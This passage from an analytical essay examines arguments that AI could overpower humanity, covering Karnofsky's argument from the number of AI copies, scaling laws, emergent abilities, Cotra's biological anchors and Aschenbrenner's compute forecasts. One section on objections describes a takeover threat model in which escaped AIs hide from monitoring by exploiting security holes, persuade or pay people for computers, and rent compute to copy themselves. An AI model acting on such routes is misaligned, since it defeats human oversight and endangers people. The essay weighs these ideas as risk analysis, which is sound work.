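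The result depends heavily on both inputs. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, the first batch falls to about 32 million. If a human-level model took only 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025, and still needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run, the first batch would be about 32,000 copies. The argument from numbers is therefore weaker at first if human-level AI takes little compute to train, although such a model might also take little compute to run, and its developer may own far more chips than one training run needs.

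Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar calculation in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that the resources used to train what he calls "powerful AI" could run millions of instances, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He compares them to a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His AIs are much cleverer than Karnofsky's, so his calculation does not show whether numbers alone would be enough to take over.

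### Objections to the argument from numbers

One objection to the budget is that a developer that spent 99% of its money renting computers for training would have enough left for only about three million of the 317 million copies. Karnofsky replied that a company that could raise a large sum for a speculative project could probably raise it again once the project had succeeded, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. This seems right, but it means that the copies would arrive over months or years, and only if somebody decided to pay for them.

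A more basic objection is that people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky's answer was that the AIs could first secure computers out of human reach, by persuading or paying people to rent property for them, or by exploiting security holes so that a company's monitoring showed nothing unusual. This is possible, but it depends less on how many AIs there are and more on how good they are at deception and hacking, and they would start out on machines that belong to someone else. Karnofsky also considered a world in which people deliberately ran very few AIs. He thought the danger would remain as long as there was a lot of computing power for hire, because an AI that escaped could still rent computers and copy itself.

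It is also unclear why the AIs would act together. If several companies build them, their aims may differ, and even small differences between powerful systems could lead them to fight each other. Karnofsky thought that similar training methods might well produce similar aims, and that the number of AIs relative to people would then matter most. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, estimated that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Coordination is easier to imagine among so few. A company that aligned one model would also have a million copies on humanity's side, but those copies might all share the same blind spots.

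Finally, people might see an AI takeover coming. Karnofsky compared the situation to a civil war, in which rebels can go quickly from quiet to open fighting once they see a chance of winning. A commenter on the essay replied that civil wars divide people with competing interests, whereas nearly everyone would lose from a takeover and so would have a reason to unite against it. The commenter conceded that humanity's record on global problems is mixed.

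Karnofsky makes a good case that AI would not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, provided it is as general as a skilled person and its copies cooperate. But the term "transformative AI" was useful partly because it did not require such generality. The system that remakes biology is transformative, yet a hundred million copies of it still could not run a conspiracy, so the argument applies only to something close to AGI.

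### The return of "superintelligence"

The older word, "superintelligence", came back into general use in 2025, though some companies had already adopted it as a goal. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to look beyond AGI to superintelligence, and that summer Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. In the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, about a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, one of the two said company heads were promising AGI in three years and superintelligence in five.

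People who wanted to stop these companies also used the word "superintelligence". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, appeared in September 2025. Cotra summarized the book as describing a fairly sudden step from ordinary chatbots to a machine compared with which people are like cats, mice or ants. The following month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

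"Transformative AI" would be a poor term for such a ban, because a law cannot easily forbid a growth rate, and a ban on anything with large economic effects would cover products that most people want. The problem with "AGI" was that it had come to mean too little. Cotra described a 2024 panel where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of about ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030. Eight then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about this, some of them said that AGI more or less existed already.

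"Superintelligence" may also lose its original meaning. In 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used it for a personal assistant that would help each user pursue their own goals, which is far from what Bostrom meant. Some writers avoid all the older terms. Amodei lists the properties of "powerful AI", and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI will do a specific share of AI research.

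The usefulness of transformative AI as a category depends largely on how much time passes between AI that transforms the economy and AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that there will be no such period, because either progress will slow down or superintelligence will make the world unrecognizable. Cotra allows for a short gap. She thinks AI will probably beat the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s, and might then need a year or two to get robots making more chips and robots. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* similarly treats office work separately, because robots have lagged behind chatbots and AI might do much of that work well before it can clean a house.

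Even a few years would matter, because the leading companies plan to use AIs of about this level to help make their successors safe. Economists and funders also have good reasons to keep a term for large effects, and *A personal letter on transformative AI*, from spring 2026, describes work on a Coefficient Giving programme that still has "transformative AI" in its name. But an effect on the economy is too general for the capability premise, which has to specify what the AIs can do and how many of them can run at once. Both depend heavily on computing power.

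## The scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson

People who expect more computing power to lead to superintelligence usually draw on three ideas, and often conflate them. The bitter lesson is advice about how to do AI research. Scaling laws are measurements of how a model's error falls as its training is scaled up. The scaling hypothesis is a prediction that enlarging known kinds of neural network will be enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. Only the scaling hypothesis describes a route to superintelligence, and one can follow the bitter lesson and trust the scaling laws without believing it.

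Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* in 2019. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. In chess, many researchers had tried to give programs a master's understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his account, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off while computing power keeps getting cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that can keep improving with more computation.

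The bitter lesson is a rule of thumb that Sutton drew from cases he chose. It ranks methods but does not predict when AI will advance, how fast, or to what level of ability. It does not favour language models in particular, and Sutton later criticised them for learning from what people have written. Researchers also still have to discover the general methods. For example, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates only from 2017.

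### What the scaling laws measure

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. The loss fell along a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in training compute, C, multiplied it by the same fraction:

loss ∝ C^−0.05

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, fell as a power law as training compute grew. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Some of the paper's trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the depth of the network mattered little. A developer could therefore train small, cheap models and forecast how well a large, expensive one would predict text.

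Extra compute can go toward a larger model or more data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised using most of it for size: with ten times the compute, a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that the same increase in compute called for about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. The 2020 study had not matched it to the length of each run. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about as much compute.

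Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

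In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from one of the original paper's graphs and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original values fitted the recovered points poorly, and the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

Either version can show what ten times the compute does. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and Chinchilla used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With ten times as much, N and D each grow by √10. The table shows E plus the remaining error at each level, using the values given above for the original fit and less rounded ones for the re-estimate:

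| Compute | Original fit | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.690 + 0.247 = 1.937 | 1.817 + 0.157 = 1.974 |
| 10 times | 1.690 + 0.175 = 1.865 | 1.817 + 0.104 = 1.921 |
| 100 times | 1.690 + 0.124 = 1.814 | 1.817 + 0.069 = 1.886 |

Ten times the compute lowers the part of the loss above E, the only part any model could remove, by 29% on the original fit and 34% on the newer one. The total loss falls by only 3.7% and 2.7%, respectively. On the original fit, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

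The constant E represents the unpredictability of text itself. Many words could follow "She opened the drawer and took out a", and no amount of intelligence would reveal which one the writer chose. A model whose loss fell to E would predict text as well as anything could, and far better than people do, so E doesn't cap models at the human level.

However, nobody has measured E directly. The two fits use nearly the same data, but their estimates of E differ by 0.13, slightly more than the drop in loss that either fit predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The formula forecasts the next model's loss fairly well but is much worse at estimating how much further loss can fall.

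### Gwern's prediction

Soon after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern based a claim about intelligence on these curves in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. According to the strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear by itself because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data. Gwern compared this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

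He attributed a weak version of the scaling hypothesis to DeepMind. On this view, AGI needs the right algorithms, which researchers must invent and tune piece by piece, somewhat like rebuilding a brain one module at a time. Researchers can then scale up each piece. Both versions require computing power, but on the weak one a shortage of ideas could halt progress however many chips were available.

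Gwern's main evidence for the strong version was GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but had much the same design. Its loss still followed the scaling curve, although many people had expected diminishing returns. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. Gwern described it as an old architecture, trained only on text, for roughly five million dollars. Much larger and better models were therefore affordable, and he saw no sign in the curves of where the gains would stop.

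Gwern also explained why predicting text might produce intelligence. He measured a model's error in bits per character. A program that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning words brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense. The remaining errors involve harder problems, and fixing them barely changes the average. Knowing that "she" rather than "he" goes with the name Janelle reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, and noticing that a character who died ten sentences ago can't be speaking reduces it by far less. People's error is about 0.7 bits. A model that matched them, he argued, would have to understand nearly everything that people understand when they read.

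Gwern had doubts about this argument himself. It shows that a good enough predictor would be intelligent, but not that training will produce one, which might take more text than exists or a model too large to build. The most important abilities could also depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure. GPT-3 eased some of his doubts because the new ability appeared at a model size that a company could afford.

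Gwern mistakenly thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits and the second in nats (natural-log units). GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the reduction was about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, since the same leap in ability came with a smaller fall in loss. The error also shows how loosely anyone could connect loss to ability. Gwern wrote that he knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that the leap would come where it did, or who could tell what a further 30% cut in loss would bring.

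Two years later, Gwern reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the scaling trends had continued. His more specific forecasts did less well. He expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and later called this his most important mistake. He also expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by doctored images, a forecast he later marked as not yet proven.

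### From the hypothesis to an argument about risk

The scaling hypothesis supports the capability premise through an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's error falls predictably as its training grows.
2. Lower error brings new abilities, eventually including those needed to overpower people.
3. Companies will pay for more scale.
4. So very capable AI will arrive without any new insight.

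The first premise has the best support. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss before training finished, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But each scaling law describes a fixed training recipe over the range tested. The advice about model size changed substantially within two years, and the fitted constants changed again two years after that. The formula also requires data to grow along with the model, and enough data may not exist.

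In 2020 the third premise looked the weakest. Gwern thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race, because most laboratories did not believe in scaling. It took a product, ChatGPT, to change their minds. Investors pay for abilities that customers want rather than for lower loss, so the third premise depends on the second. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. If so, money is not always enough. Whether spending, chips and data can keep growing is a separate question from what more of them would achieve.

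### From error to ability

The largest gap in the argument is in the second premise. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes how overall loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Its clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. A developer could have forecast the full model's loss quite well without knowing that it would be able to add three-digit numbers.

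*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

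| Chance of each token being right | Chance of the whole answer being right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in the left column looks like a sudden leap in the right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the leap largely disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

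This explains many of the jumps well, but it is less reassuring than the word "mirage" implies. All-or-nothing scoring often suits dangerous abilities, since an attack on a computer network may fail if one step is wrong. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if someone picks it in advance and knows what value corresponds to real success. Partial credit also does not remove every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even under smoother scoring.

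Whichever side is right about suddenness, nobody has a reliable way to convert a forecast of the loss into a forecast of abilities that no model has yet shown. After OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi, 2026). Gwern made almost the same admission in 2020.

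### Three kinds of scaling

The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws cover only pretraining. Since about 2024, companies have also scaled up reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering. Each kind of scaling has its own costs, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the others.

Pretraining corrects the model at every token and builds broad ability. Reinforcement learning may give a single reward after thousands of tokens, so it yields much less information per unit of compute, but it can reward the model for solving a problem rather than for imitating someone who did. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result.

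More compute at answering time lets a model think longer or try repeatedly without changing its weights. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would solve it 92% of the time in 50 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if p is above zero and something can pick out a correct attempt. The developer also pays for this compute again with every answer. If AIs need long thinking to reach their best performance, fewer copies can run on the same chips, which weakens Karnofsky's argument that they could defeat humanity through their numbers.

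How much the newer kinds of scaling matter became much clearer when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published his company's pretraining losses on 22 November. Anthropic then set these beside scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A Chinese article about both companies' charts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures:

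| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A model that predicts text well before further training has a low loss. This helps, but it no longer comes close to determining what the finished model can do. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

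The timing fits too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers were scaling up reinforcement learning and the compute models use when answering, and models began to write out their reasoning. These changes came within a few months of each other, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered most. One measure, from a test that allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

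In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much everything other than pretraining contributed to progress. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their capability scores to their pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35 to 75%) did not depend on predicting text better. He was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, which may use reinforcement learning quite differently.

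### Whether the curve still holds

Pachocki regards most modern AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. A good predictor is a good compressor because the more probable a token is under the model, the fewer bits it takes to encode. A token with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. He proposed that laboratories track progress by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

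His figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss had changed very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. An unreleased model from November, excluded from the fit, had reached a loss of 0.732.

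So pretraining has not hit a wall, though many people believed in 2024 and 2025 that it had. The reason for the sudden drop in loss is less clear. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement. Newer models train more on code, so a test on code might overstate their improvement. Ivanov's results make the worry about code less serious, because measuring perplexity on code rather than web text made little difference in his models.

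The LessWrong user gw proposed a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems after two years of trouble and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using a large stock of idle computing power. If so, the drop is mostly catching up and will not continue at the same rate.

Anthropic's figures give this some support. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year in the first period and at a rate of about 0.04 a year in the second. Anthropic's rate of improvement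 therefore roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. That would make sense if much of OpenAI's jump came from its own earlier delay, though the comparison is rough because it covers so few models.

None of this tests the scaling laws, because they relate loss to compute and the published graphs show loss by date. A company can lower its loss with a larger training run, which moves it along the old curve, or with better data and algorithms, which shift the whole curve downward. Better data and algorithms seem to have been very important at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

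Although loss has fallen faster, METR found no speed-up of similar size in OpenAI's scores on the capability index. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to relying on it because the reinforcement learning that follows does not affect it.

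The argument's conclusion that very capable AI will arrive "without any new insight" is therefore hard to accept as it stands. Reasoning models needed a new way of combining old ideas, and better methods account for much of the fall in loss in 2026. A defender of the strong hypothesis can answer that none of this resembles the missing theory of intelligence that sceptics used to demand. In 2020 Gwern had already imagined adding reinforcement learning and planning to a large pretrained network. That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the hypothesis to the claim that general methods, a great deal of computing power and a steady supply of moderate improvements will be enough.

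The weaker claim fits the evidence much better, and it still supports the capability premise. If it is right, progress depends on how quickly researchers find the improvements, which the scaling laws do not predict. That pace depends partly on computing power. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

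## Forecasts from computing power and algorithmic efficiency

If progress depends heavily on computing power, one can try to forecast when dangerous AI will arrive by estimating how much computing power it would take and when somebody could pay for it. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, is the best-known attempt. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. Because the human brain was the only general intelligence available for comparison, she estimated several amounts of computation that might correspond to training a brain, and called them biological anchors.

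### From a brain to an amount of training

Cotra started from her central estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She allowed the model ten times as much in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains, as Karnofsky explains in a summary of her report. The total computation needed for training also depends on how long the training lasts, and Epoch AI's guide to the report sets out her four answers to that question.

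The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds, the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason was that a low figure would have implied that some programs in 2020, which clearly weren't transformative, had a good chance of being so.

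The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any given time and that the average animal performed about as much computation as a nematode worm.

The neural network anchor uses the brain only to set the size of the model. The amount of training comes from experience with machine learning:

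training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during one second. Larger models need more examples, and Cotra used scaling laws to estimate how many. The last factor, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This is about a second for a model predicting the next word, but it might be months for one learning to run a research project. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges. Examples in the short range last about 32 seconds on average, so her median of 10³² FLOP corresponds to roughly 300 trillion examples.

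The genome anchor is similar, but assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. It also assumes long horizons, because in evolution it takes a long time to become clear whether a change to the genome has helped.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
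| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are much too low.

### From an amount of training to a year

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP by Cotra's estimate, so the computation in the medium-horizon anchor would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. She projected three trends that would make it affordable. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of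 the GDP of the richest country.

If algorithmic efficiency doubles and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, each improves about a thousandfold in 25 years. Together, these improvements reduce the medium-horizon anchor's estimate of the cost of training a transformative model by a factor of a million, to about $300 billion. That is about 1% of the current US economy, so on this anchor such a model would become affordable around 2045.

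Cotra did the calculation for each year and each anchor. The probability for a given year is the weighted share of her estimates of the training requirement that the largest project could afford by then. This probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. These dates are for when training becomes affordable, which may be earlier than when someone does it. She thought the method probably gave too high a probability for the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too low a one for later decades, when researchers would probably have found other routes.

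Cotra has since moved her forecast earlier more than once. In her 2022 update, her median was about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The main reason was that she had lowered the threshold to AI able to automate most AI research, since such AI could soon produce AI that automates the rest of science. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. By February 2026, according to Wiblin, she expected AI research to be automated in the early 2030s.

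Her near-term probabilities had risen too. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year at 10%. By this she meant that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative but did not change the 10% estimate. By then she was basing her forecasts on what models could do and hardly at all on comparisons with the brain.

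### The parameter that went wrong

Much of the gap between the 2050 forecast and later ones comes from one input. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used a 2025 review by John Crox to compare Cotra's assumptions with what happened. The comparison uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If new methods reach the same performance with a third of the computation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶.

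Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. However, she had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and the measured improvement was about 200% a year, which is a tripling.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her forecast. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no system yet performs. Later work suggested that she should have assumed faster progress instead, since efficiency seems to improve much faster on hard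 tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

A 2023 model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development, and had a median of 2043. Using the measured growth rates in Davidson's model, Crox got 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had criticized Cotra's model for entering such rates as single values, which made the result look more certain than it was. This criticism seems right, because Cotra's report used anchors spanning 13 orders of magnitude but allowed for almost no uncertainty in the rate that turned out to matter most.

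### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast on trends in past models, without using the brain as a reference point. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, counts the orders of magnitude of effective compute between past models, describes how much more capable the models became, and estimates how many more orders of magnitude are coming. He estimated that increases in compute and improvements in algorithms each added about half an order of magnitude a year. His third source of progress was "unhobbling", or removing handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has.

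| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in orders of magnitude | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms, in orders of magnitude | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size would lead to something like an expert with a PhD, so he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher. His best guess of five orders of magnitude in four years was slightly generous by his own figures, because half an order of magnitude a year from each of computing power and algorithmic efficiency adds up to four. The fifth depends on the larger of the computing clusters he thought companies might build.

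Aschenbrenner couldn't measure unhobbling on the same scale, but he had evidence that its effect was large. GPT-4's success rate on METR's agent tasks rose from 5% to nearly 40% as developers improved its post-training, tools and surrounding software while keeping the same underlying model. He expected another large gain from longer thinking. GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, while a few million would correspond to months of human thought. In the board game Hex, using 16 times as much computation during play made up for a tenfold reduction in training computation. If language models were similar, thinking 10,000 times longer would be worth about a thousandfold increase in training computation.

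Two and a half years later, most of his inputs look about right. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 12 to 60 times more, on course for the two orders of magnitude he forecast by the end of 2027. He had suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and to catch their own mistakes, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, three months after the essay. He expected models to master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, within a generation or two. At the time, the best model scored about 60% and specialists about 80%. OpenAI's o3 passed the specialists in December 2024. He also thought that a leading laboratory might get stuck while its rivals moved ahead, which fits the account of OpenAI's two years of trouble with pretraining.

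The count was less reliable about where the gains would come from. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, at most about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4, yet they are far more capable. Better methods and unhobbling contributed more to the gains than a count of raw compute would suggest.

Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company and finishes projects lasting weeks, has only partly arrived. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. This doesn't refute his forecast, because his deadline is still a year away. But the hardest part of the forecast is inferring what kind of work a model could do from orders of magnitude of growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and he bases that inference on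 a comparison between models and schoolchildren.

### The newest figures

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year, faster than Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude, or about threefold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while if each training run uses a larger share of the chips or lasts longer. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense.

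Spending has kept up so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though only part of this money goes into training.

In July 2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4, then a year old, although the trend implies that someone should have trained a model with five times as much computing power by then. Companies may have stopped disclosing their largest runs, or growth may have slowed.

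Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. They estimated an efficiency gain of about threefold a year after restricting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition between sellers, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. Because their figure is for the cost of running models, its agreement with estimates of training efficiency may be partly luck.

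Other estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the training compute of models that reached the same score on an index of benchmarks, and estimates that the compute needed for a given score halves every two months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of efficiency gains from several-fold to tenfold a year or more, and relaxing some statistical assumptions changes certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain attributed to "algorithmic progress" may also come from better data rather than better algorithms.

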